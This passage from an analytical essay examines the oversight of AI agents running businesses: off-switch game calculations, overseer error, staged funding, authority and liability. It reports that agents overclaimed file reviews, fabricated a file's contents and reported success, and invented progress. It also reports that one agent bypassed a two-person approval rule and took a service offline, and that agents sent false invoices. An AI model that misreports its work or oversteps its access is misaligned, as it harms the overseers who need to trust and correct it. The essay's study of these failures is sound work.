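and doing nothing is worth zero. An overseer who always judges correctly would approve the contract when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 1,000p. An overseer who is right with probability q, whether the contract is good or bad, makes asking worth

1,000pq − 1,500(1 − p)(1 − q)

| Agent's probability that the contract is good | Best result without asking | Result of asking a perfect overseer | How often the overseer must be right for asking to pay |
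|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0 (do nothing) | $500 | More than 60% |
| 0.7 | $250 (sign) | $700 | More than 61% |
| 0.95 | $875 (sign) | $950 | More than 93% |
| 1 | $1,000 (sign) | $1,000 | Never pays |

An agent that is 70% sure its action is good gains $450 on average by letting a perfect overseer stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

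The third and fourth rows show that an agent that is certain gains nothing from even a perfect overseer, and that for such an agent any chance of a wrong refusal makes asking worse than signing. This is a serious problem in practice, because agents tend to be overconfident, as Kaddour's team found in programming tests. An agent that had copied the wrong number of tenants from a brochure might be quite sure of its orders. Designers can't solve this by making an agent as unsure as possible. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, such an agent would be ineffective because it couldn't tell which actions were worth proposing.

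The overseer's judgement matters equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For an agent whose belief about the value U of an action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived the gain from asking as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the chance that the overseer allows an action of value U, π′ is how steeply that chance rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows when the agent is unsure and the overseer's decisions track the real value. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the overseer's corrections were random.

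The kind of error also matters. In Anthropic's experiment, people mostly erred by approving dangerous commands. Suppose the landlord approves every good contract but stops only 13.6% of the bad ones. If the agent is 70% sure a contract is good, asking the landlord would raise the expected result only from $250 to about $311. An overseer who approves nearly everything therefore provides little protection, even though the agent has little reason to resist.

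The original game has only one decision, but a venture involves many. An agent that watches its overseer for months may become more certain of what she wants and so gain less by deferring to her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated version of the game in which a robot infers a person's preferences from her orders. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of her does better by occasionally disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less and less over time, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

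That result depends on the robot having an accurate model of her. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose the landlord's agent doesn't know that she values her tenants' goodwill. When she orders it to cut prices, it will conclude from the profit figures that she has made a mistake. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience while such gaps are likely.

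Neth (2025) raises two more basic objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An agent may not value learning what its overseer wants, and even if it does, it may not be certain that her decision will show what she wants. The game also assumes that the overseer is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source would have less reason to leave the decision to her.

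Today's language models aren't built to calculate p and q before every action, so the game is a better guide to what a good design would need than to how these models will behave. The data on their behaviour are modestly encouraging. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. But Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

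### When the overseer is wrong

An overseer can also do harm by stopping a sound plan, for instance after a single weak week. Such mistakes can outnumber her correct decisions to stop a plan, even if she is fairly skilled. Suppose 20 of 100 ventures have a mistaken plan, and an overseer stops 80% of the mistaken plans and 20% of the sound ones, which is 16 of each. If stopping a mistaken plan saves $2,000 and stopping a sound one forfeits $5,000, her interventions cost a net $48,000.

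She could reduce this cost by trying milder measures first, such as asking the agent for its evidence or holding new orders for a day. Little is lost if the plan turns out to be sound. Closing the shop makes sense when the evidence against the plan is strong or the next loss would be too large to bear.

Overseers can also impose bad plans, as the people who signed Andon Market's lease may have done. An agent may struggle to resist a bad order, since both Anthropic and Andon Labs found their agents too eager to please. An operator who wants honest objections could ask the agent, before it carries out an order, to write down what it expects to happen. The operator's idea would then be tested in the same way as the agent's own ideas, and a later session of the agent wouldn't mistake the order for something it had found to be true.

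We can't tell from the published figures on approvals and interruptions how often overseers are wrong in this way. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, but we don't know how many of those would have worked. Simulations could help. In Business Arena, for instance, researchers could let an overseer intervene in some copies of a saved shop, leave the others alone, and compare the results.

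## How do agent judgement, markets and overseers act together on a failing venture?

A blind spot in the agent can also weaken the checks that the market and an overseer provide, because the agent decides which market data to collect and writes many of the reports that its overseer reads. An operator therefore can't rely on those checks to catch everything the agent misses.

### Who supplies the evidence

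In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues let the agent running a simulated software company decide what information to gather. An agent running a shop has the same choice. If it believes sandwiches will sell, it might record sandwich sales by the hour and never ask why people walk past. Its accounts would be accurate, but nobody reading them would learn that those people wanted soup.

Agents' reports add further errors. HurumoAI's agents invented progress, but agents also mislead their readers about routine work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review jobs, such as checking a payments service before release, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had read. All the files fitted in the context window, and the instructions didn't encourage cheating. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs,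 the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes worse conduct when something blocks the work. For example, an agent that couldn't download a file made up its contents and reported success.

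The overseer can investigate for herself, but she may miss the problem if she checks the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent whose work sometimes had hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't run the check that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. For the kiosk with the outdated brochure, the check that matters is counting the people in the building, though adding up the sales is easier.

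An overseer's goals also affect what she questions. A landlord who shares in the kiosk's profit has little reason to ask why the prices went up. Andon Labs' founders, by contrast, have reason to examine how their AI-run shop behaves. Observer quotes a blog post in which they say they monitor every interaction there, and a podcast on which one of them, Lukas Petersson, said that failures are fine because they provide information. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, the founders plan to keep the shop open for the full three-year lease, although it had lost $62,000 after four months. (Other reports imply that the total loss a month later was only about $40,000, so one figure may be wrong or the two may cover different costs.) These overseers will probably notice odd conduct quickly, but losses alone won't make them close the shop.

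### An illustrative calculation

The probabilities in this example are invented. A venture with a mistaken plan has $30,000 and loses $2,000 a week, so it will run out of money after 15 weeks. With probability 0.5, the agent sees the problem after one week and stops the losses. Otherwise it never does. A person reviews the venture every fourth week and catches the error with probability d each time. If the agent never notices, the expected loss in dollars is

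8,000d + 16,000(1 − d)d + 24,000(1 − d)²d + 30,000(1 − d)³

If the overseer reads the raw accounts, d is 0.8 and the loss when the agent doesn't notice comes to $9,968. Averaging that with the $2,000 lost when the agent does notice gives about $5,980. If she reads only the agent's summary, d is 0.1 and the average is about $14,030.

| What the overseer reads | Expected loss | Chance that only bankruptcy ends the losses | Expected loss with a $10,000 limit |
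|---|---|---|---|
| Raw accounts | $5,980 | 0.4% | $5,200 |
| The agent's summary | $14,030 | 36% | $5,900 |

Even an honest summary can cause this, because the overseer is needed exactly when the agent hasn't noticed the problem, and an agent can't report what it hasn't noticed. To make up for an overseer who reads only summaries, the agent would have to notice the problem about 83% of the time instead of 50%.

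The calculation also treats each review as an independent chance to catch the error. But an overseer who asks the same questions every month may keep missing it. If she either catches the error at the first review or never does, the expected loss with raw accounts rises to $7,200.

A hard limit that closes the venture after it has lost $10,000 removes most of the difference between the two overseers. But it would also close a sound venture that loses $2,000 a week for eight weeks before it starts to earn. Suppose each such closure forfeits $20,000 in later profit. With an overseer who reads only summaries, the limit saves about $8,100 per mistaken venture, so it saves money overall if mistaken ventures outnumber sound but slow ones by at least 2.5 to 1. With an overseer who reads the accounts, it saves only about $780 per mistaken venture, so the ratio would have to be about 26 to 1. A hard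 limit is therefore most useful to an operator who knows little about what the agent is doing.

The Stockholm café shows how hard it can be to tell a slow start from a bad plan. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May 2026 the café's agent had spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. Andon Labs' staff hoped that set-up costs explained the gap. The balance couldn't confirm whether they were right, but the agent's orders gave a better clue, because they included 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

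### Errors in common

An operator with no time to read the raw accounts might have a second agent read them, but this helps less if the two agents make the same mistakes. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) followed many agents through a series of tasks, and about 30% of their answers were wrong or missing. When two agents running on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect about 42%. On these rough figures, when one copy was wrong, the other was wrong too about two thirds of the time. A second copy would therefore catch some errors, but far fewer than an equally able reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the first agent's. Some of the overlap must come from tasks that are hard for any model.

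People can share an agent's errors too. If the landlord supplied the brochure that listed the building as having 900 occupants, she will see nothing odd in orders based on it. Her approval adds no evidence for the plan, because she and the agent are relying on the same source.

### When the checks disagree

Suppose the kiosk agent wants to switch from sandwiches to soup, and the landlord refuses. If she refuses because she wants her tenants to have sandwiches, she should get her way without having to prove anything, since the goal is hers to set. If she only doubts that soup will sell, they disagree about a fact, and they would learn more from a two-week trial than from either one's confidence. Before the trial, both should write down what sales would change their minds.

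The landlord's decision should stand until there is evidence against it, because she bears the losses and agents tend to be overconfident. But a refusal that causes four weeks of delay costs $8,000 at $2,000 a week, so she should have to give a reason for blocking a $300 trial that she can stop at any time. A pivot that commits the venture to a new lease needs much stronger evidence, even if she likes the idea. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

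When sales look good but the overseer suspects harm, she should be able to halt the activity on weak evidence. Sales don't reflect harm to outsiders, such as the strangers whom Bottleneck Labs' agents invoiced. If a pause costs $200 in profit and the suspected harm would cost others $5,000, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds 4%. A permanent ban needs more evidence, in this case the messages the agent sent and accounts from the people who received them. The agent's own view shouldn't decide the matter, since an agent can talk itself into misconduct, as the Qwen agent did.

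The agent and the overseer can also agree on a mistaken plan. Nobody inside the venture will then object, so the correction has to come from a rule they set earlier or from somebody outside. If the plan predicted 60 sandwich sales a day by March and the kiosk sells 25, the plan should end unless they can point to new evidence for it, however confident they both are. A loss limit should bind them in the same way.

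An agent and its staff can agree for a long time on decisions that hurt customers. *Entrepreneur* reports that Andon Market's agent, Luna, approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close for the day. Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder before dismissing the worker.

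### Money in stages

Investors in new companies have long had to decide whether to keep funding a plan that the founder understands better than they do. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, usually invest in several rounds. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied 794 companies financed by such firms. The investors gathered information periodically and kept the option to stop funding companies that had little chance of a stock market listing. They checked more often in industries with few physical assets and heavy spending on research, where investors can recover less money and have more trouble seeing how it is being used.

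Each payment buys some progress and the right to decide later whether to pay again. *Venture Capital as Portfolios of Compound Options* (Hillenbrand and Stafford, 2025) values startups on this basis. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) examines 464 financing rounds in 290 German companies. Some contracts released money at milestones agreed in advance, some left the next round to a new negotiation, and many mixed the two.

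In the illustrative venture, the operator could release the $30,000 in three payments of $10,000. The overseer would still read summaries every fourth week, but she would also read the raw accounts before each new payment, in weeks five and ten. The expected loss would be about $6,920, half the loss with summaries alone. It would be only about $940 more than if she read the raw accounts at every review, which would take three thorough reviews instead of two. Unlike a hard limit, this arrangement would let a sound but slow venture continue if she recognised it as sound.

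Staged funding works only if someone is willing to withhold the money. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, examined American venture capital investments from 1989 to 2004 and found that firms became less likely to end an investment as they joined more rounds, even though expected returns were falling. Guler attributes this more to office politics and pressure from co-investors than to individual psychology. *Pulling the Plug* (2018) found that firms vary in how readily they end failing projects, and that this partly explains differences in their long-run performance. An overseer who has told her own boss that the AI café will succeed may face similar pressure. It would help to set the condition for the next payment before the current one is spent, and to have someone else check whether the venture has met it.

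### Formal and real authority

An overseer can hold the right to decide and still have little influence on what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. E is the probability that the principal succeeds, and e the probability that the subordinate does. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how closely their interests agree. If she has the final say, her expected gain before the cost of investigating is

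EB + (1 − E)eαB

When she is informed, she picks her own favourite. When she isn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a project she picked blindly would probably be worse. If the subordinate has the final say, she expects eαB + (1 − e)EB. For the same E and e, keeping the final say is therefore worth

E · e · (1 − α) · B

Suppose a project is worth $10,000, the subordinate is informed 90% of the time, and α is 0.7. The final say is then worth $2,160 to a principal who is informed 80% of the time, but only $270 to one who is informed 10% of the time. A landlord who signs every order without knowing what is in it therefore has very little control.

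The model may even overstate how safely an uninformed overseer can approve an AI agent's plans. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate may have different goals from his superior but knows the facts, so approving his proposal usually does no great harm. An agent with a mistaken plan may share its operator's goals exactly but have the facts wrong.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. It argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers sign off every decision. If the kiosk agent offers the landlord a choice of three soup menus, she may never think about closing the kiosk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also argues that if approving an agent's requests is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the official policy allows. It proposes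 checking for this by planting bad requests, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

An agent can also get around formal authority. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

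### Agents that are fast and easy to copy

One of Aghion and Tirole's main results probably applies poorly to AI agents. In their model, a subordinate works less hard at finding good projects if his boss often overrules him, so the boss can gain by interfering less, or even by being too busy to interfere. An AI agent has no career or private benefit to lose, and there is no obvious reason for it to research suppliers less carefully because a person checks its choices. The main reason to leave it alone is to save the overseer's time.

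In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal checks a project less carefully when overloaded or when the project will soon lose its value. An agent that works around the clock can make every decision look urgent. Reviews on fixed dates also work badly for agents, because an agent can spend a whole stage's money in an afternoon. Payments tied to spending, or to the number of irreversible actions, would keep pace with the agent. For reversible actions, the operator could use what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without approval and the principal can still reverse the decision at some cost.

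If an operator opens 100 kiosks with the same notes, one false figure could cost $200,000 a week at the loss rate in the example, but a person who finds it in one kiosk can correct it in all of them. It would be safer to try the plan in five kiosks first and copy it only after it has met its forecast. One person can't read 100 sets of accounts closely, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as an open question how many agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

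*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI system's authority continuously as evidence about it arrives, much as investors give more money to companies that do well. This would avoid giving a new agent too much power, but a good record doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay careful. In the study of paired agents, checking fell from 83% of the first ten tasks to 68% of later ones. Wrong answers became slightly rarer over the same period, so the agents may have dropped only unnecessary checks.

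### Experiments on autonomy and review

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied both an agent's freedom and the quality of human review in a venture lasting months. The closest is *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), in which agents made tools in a crafting game and asked a human expert for help after a set number of failures. For a stone pickaxe, raising that number from one to three cut the human's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. But on such multi-stage tasks, too much autonomy made agents more likely to get into a position they couldn't recover from. A venture has many more stages, which is a reason to ask for help early, but an agent running one may not know when it has failed, as it does in the game.

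Other experiments vary only part of the arrangement. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested agents on the same 12 financial tasks with either brief or detailed instructions. They passed 49.0% of the checkpoints with brief instructions and 69.4% with detailed ones, at about the same cost. The study calls these conditions high and low autonomy, but the detailed instructions also contained more information, and no person reviewed the work along the way. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants approved every message, only the sensitive ones, or none, but the study measured their trust and privacy concerns, not whether they caught mistakes.

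Incident records can't show how often each kind of failure occurs, because nobody reports the days when an agent works properly. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 reported failures into 12 types and found every type at both low and high autonomy, which is good evidence that keeping a person involved doesn't rule out any of them.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review an agent will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed humans to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%, about a third more.

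## Who pays when an AI agent's venture fails?

Suppose the coffee kiosk has closed with $27,000 of debts and $7,000 left in cash and equipment. The agent placed the orders, set the worker's hours and dealt with customers, but it can't owe the money because present law doesn't count software as a legal person, which is anything that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. Courts generally treat an agent as its operator's tool. If the operator ran the kiosk in her own name, the debts are hers and creditors can pursue her savings.

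### The debts of one kiosk

The suppliers don't have to show that the operator saw the orders. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed its terms. An absurd bargain may be an exception, since a buyer who knows a price is a mistake usually can't hold the seller to it. Andon Labs could probably have used this rule against the customer who ordered a Tesla Cybertruck from its vending agent.

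The worker's formal employer, which at Andon Market is Andon Labs, owes her wages and is also responsible for how the agent treats staff. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that from July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A manager's approval of the system's decision won't satisfy the law, which also requires separate evidence. If the law had applied when Luna dismissed a worker for lateness, someone at Andon Labs might have had to check the attendance records.

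A landlord can claim unpaid rent from whoever signed the lease, and customers can claim refunds from the seller. People harmed by an agent may have no contract with its operator, so they often have to show that somebody was at fault. Anyone who had paid a false invoice from Bottleneck Labs' agents could have asked for the money back, but would first have had to notice that the invoice was false.

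Many operators would set up a company to run the kiosk. The company then owes the debts, and its owner normally loses only what she put in (limited liability). But a landlord may make her guarantee the rent personally, courts sometimes disregard a company that its owner has abused, and she remains liable for her own negligence. The table shows a simplified US bankruptcy in which none of these exceptions applies. Wages come first, up to a cap, and the other creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims.

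| Creditor | Claim | Company pays | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Suppliers | $6,000 | $1,200 | $4,800 |
| Landlord | $8,000 | $1,600 | $6,400 |
| Customers with refund claims | $1,000 | $200 | $800 |
| Customer who fell ill after eating a sandwich | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

The suppliers could have asked for cash on delivery, and the landlord could have asked for a guarantee, but the customer who fell ill never agreed to give the company credit and had no chance to ask for protection.

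### False statements and injuries

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in Canada, made an early ruling on a chatbot's false statement in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out such claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

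The tribunal took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision against Air Canada gives operators only limited guidance, because small-claims decisions of this kind don't bind other courts and the airline never explained its argument. The legal scholar Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Moffatt won on the ground that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so an operator who could show careful testing might defend a similar claim more successfully.

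According to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025), a California law signed in October 2025 stops the developer of an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI acted autonomously. The statute also applies to anyone who modified or used the AI, which would include a shop's operator. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

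The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, goes further for some kinds of harm. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

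If the kiosk agent told a customer that a sandwich contained no nuts and she had an allergic reaction, she might have a claim against the software's manufacturer. The operator might also count as a manufacturer if she developed the software around the model herself. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It doesn't help an unpaid supplier or somebody who paid a false invoice.

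### Software in charge of a company

Four US states have passed laws against AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, weather or plants. Tennessee's law, which became a public act in April 2026, excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of a "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2025). Sponsors of such bills often want to stop companies from blaming their software. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes a sponsor who feared that firms running self-driving cars would shift responsibility for a crash onto the AI.

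AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that these laws have little immediate effect, because AI systems had no legal rights or duties to begin with. The laws mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood later. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that a challenge to Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds was pending in June.

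The four laws also don't settle whether software can run a company that is a legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for years that it can. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), a common American company form whose owners are called members. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the steps. A founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member, has it adopt an operating agreement to do whatever the software decides, and transfers the software and any equipment to it. She then gives up her membership, which leaves the LLC with no members. The company can still own property, sign contracts and be sued, but no person controls it from inside.

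Matthew Scherer, another lawyer, objects that courts wouldn't let an LLC continue after its only member had left, because this would defeat the purpose of the law. Bayern replies that the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both. He adds that one state allowing this would be enough, since other states usually let the state where a company was formed govern its internal affairs. This seems a good answer to the narrow objection about members, though a legislature could remove the option at any time. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI from leadership positions in a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

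In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts that Bayern's method works and considers it dangerous. LoPucki expects companies run by software to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. The company would give the software an identity to hide behind, and the company could quickly move to another legal system if regulators became interested. Bayern notes that the company would remain subject to regulation and a state could seek to dissolve it. The company would also need a way to hire a lawyer, or it might lose lawsuits by default.

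Creditors of Bayern's company face a simpler problem. Once the company's money is gone, there is no owner to ask for more, and perhaps nobody ever read its accounts.

### Too little to lose

The economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court might order, so it has too little reason to prevent harm. Let c be the cost of a precaution, p the chance of an accident, H the harm and A the company's assets. People as a whole are best off when c + pH is as low as possible. The company's expected cost is only

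c + p · min(H, A)

because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose the kiosk company has $5,000, and that checking ingredients costs $500 a year and lowers the chance of a $100,000 injury from 2% to 1%. For everyone together, the check reduces the expected cost from $2,000 to $1,500. For the company, it raises the cost from $100 to $550. The check would pay for itself only if the company had at least $50,000 to lose.

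Limited liability can also keep a harmful business open. If the kiosk earned $1,000 a year before accident costs, its owner would expect a profit of $900, even though the injuries would cost $2,000 a year on average.

A company close to bankruptcy has a further reason to take risks. Suppose it has $2,000 and owes $10,000. If it closes, the creditors get $2,000 and the owner gets nothing. It could instead spend the money on a promotion with a 10% chance of bringing in $15,000 and a 90% chance of bringing in nothing.

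| Choice | Expected total | Owner's share | Creditors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Gamble on the promotion | $1,500 | $500 | $1,000 |

The promotion is a bad investment, but the owner gains because the creditors bear most of the loss. Some legal systems discourage this by making directors contribute to a company's debts if they keep it trading when it has no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvency. Bayern's company might have no human director to hold liable.

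### Do these incentives reach the agent?

An AI agent that owns nothing has no money to lose through a failed venture or a fine, so financial incentives normally work through its operator. An operator who has to pay for injuries has a reason to reduce the risk by paying for an ingredient check, setting a spending limit or choosing a more careful model.

But an operator can unintentionally pass a bad incentive on to the agent. If the agent's only goal is a high final balance, and bankruptcy counts as zero however large the debts, the agent has the same reason to gamble as the owner in the table. It should close instead if its instructions count unpaid debts as losses, because closing then scores −$8,000 and gambling scores −$8,500 on average.

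We don't know how strongly today's agents respond to this difference. In YC-Bench, Grok 4.20 took another hopeless job with six days of money left, which looks like such a gamble but may just have been a mistake. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one agent the same nearly bankrupt company and changing only whether unpaid debts count.

A future agent might control its own money and need it to pursue its goals. AI Frontiers argues that such an agent could respond to legal penalties without being conscious, as corporations do, and suggests that a judge might cut off a lawbreaking agent's access to computing power. It concedes that nobody yet knows when legal incentives would influence an AI system. A penalty might have little effect if a copy of the agent could carry on with a different account.

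### Who should bear the loss?

Making operators fully liable puts the cost on the people who choose the agent's model, instructions and limits, and who can most easily read its records. If operators had to pay without proof of fault, an injured customer wouldn't need to find out whose carelessness caused the agent's mistake. The main objection is that a fault in the model could bankrupt a careful operator who had no way to inspect it. Liability also does little if the operator has no savings or uses a company with no assets to avoid paying.

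Compulsory insurance would pay victims even when the operator can't. It could also encourage care. If premiums only covered expected claims, insuring against the $100,000 injury would cost $2,000 a year without the ingredient check and $1,000 with it, so the kiosk company would save a net $500 by doing the check. But this works only if the insurer can verify that the agent does it. If the premium is the same either way, insurance removes even the small incentive the company had. Insurers also have little experience of agent-run businesses, and a fault in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. The EU directive allows member states to use compensation schemes where liable parties are insolvent, but doesn't require them to.

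A deposit is simpler, because the money is there before anything goes wrong and nobody has to estimate a premium. It can also stop the owner from gambling. If she had deposited $10,000 against the company's debts, she would get $2,000 back by closing now but only $1,500 on average by gambling. But to make the ingredient check worthwhile, a kiosk company with $5,000 would need a deposit of at least $45,000, more than five times the money the kiosk started with. A large firm could easily afford this, but many honest small operators couldn't afford to start.

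Registration would help when a victim can't tell who is behind an agent, as may happen with emails or invoices from strangers. Under a comparable rule for products in the EU directive, a distributor becomes liable if no manufacturer or other responsible firm in the EU can be identified and it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month. A similar rule for agents would give payment companies a reason to know whose agents they serve. But registration alone doesn't provide money to compensate victims, and the operators most likely to cause harm are the least likely to register. A state could also require proof of insurance at registration, as Tennessee did for cars in a rule passed in 2026, according to the county advisory service CTAS (2026).

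The case for giving AI limited legal status is strongest when an agent acts so independently that no human is clearly at fault. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, so banning AI liability doesn't make companies more accountable. The Regulatory Review criticises the state bans for having no expiry date and suggests requiring legislatures to renew them after ten years.

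But people could hide behind an agent with legal status as they do behind shell companies, and an agent with property rights might accumulate wealth and power at people's expense. Legal status also wouldn't get the kiosk's creditors paid unless the agent had to hold enough money or insurance to cover its debts, and lawmakers can already require that of the operator.

It therefore seems better to hold the operator of a shop like the kiosk liable and require insurance for injuries. Suppliers and landlords can usually protect themselves by asking for advance payment or a guarantee, so there is less reason to require insurance for their claims.

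## Could a mistaken long-running plan end in catastrophe?

For the worst outcomes, prevention matters far more than liability, because no payment can make up for a harm that kills many people or cannot be reversed. Insurance can compensate for smaller harms, such as a customer falling ill after eating at a kiosk.

An AI agent could cause great harm by competently pursuing a harmful goal, such as emptying strangers' bank accounts for a fraudster. It could also pursue an acceptable goal through a mistaken plan. The difference matters because a more capable agent would make the fraud worse, while an agent that is better at checking its beliefs is less likely to follow a mistaken plan. The two can overlap, though. "Make a profit" is an acceptable goal if the agent understands it as an honest shopkeeper would, but a commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, argues that a system seeking only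 profit might find theft or extortion profitable.

An agent running a kiosk with $8,000 and a mistaken plan can lose the $8,000 and leave some unpaid bills. For an ordinary business mistake to cause a catastrophe, the harm has to spread much further. This could happen if many copies of a model made the same mistake at once, if an agent did something irreversible before anyone could correct it, or if a failing agent turned to fraud or other harmful means.

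### The same mistake in a thousand shops

Suppose a thousand operators run shops on the same model, and each agent has a 5% chance this year of ordering more than it can pay for. One wholesaler supplies them all and can survive 100 unpaid bills. If the agents' errors are unrelated, about 50 shops will default, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

Suppose copies of one AI agent run a thousand shops that buy from the same wholesaler, and each shop has a one-in-twenty chance of defaulting in a given year. If the defaults are independent, the average is 50 a year and a hundred would be seven standard deviations above it, so the wholesaler is safe. But if one misleading market forecast misleads either every copy or none, the average is still 50, yet in one year out of twenty all thousand shops default together. The wholesaler then fails, and other shops with sound plans lose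 their supplier.

Real agents are probably somewhere between these extremes, because copies of one model share many errors but not all of them.

This could happen only if the shops shared a model or a set of notes, received the same misleading information at about the same time, and depended on something that couldn't absorb their combined losses. The first few failures would also have to come too late for the other shops to learn from them. Different models, staggered openings or a limit on the wholesaler's credit could each prevent this. To cause a catastrophe and not just bankrupt a wholesaler, the agents would have to control a large part of something like the food supply or the payment system, and no venture run by an agent has come close to that.

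### Acts that nobody can undo

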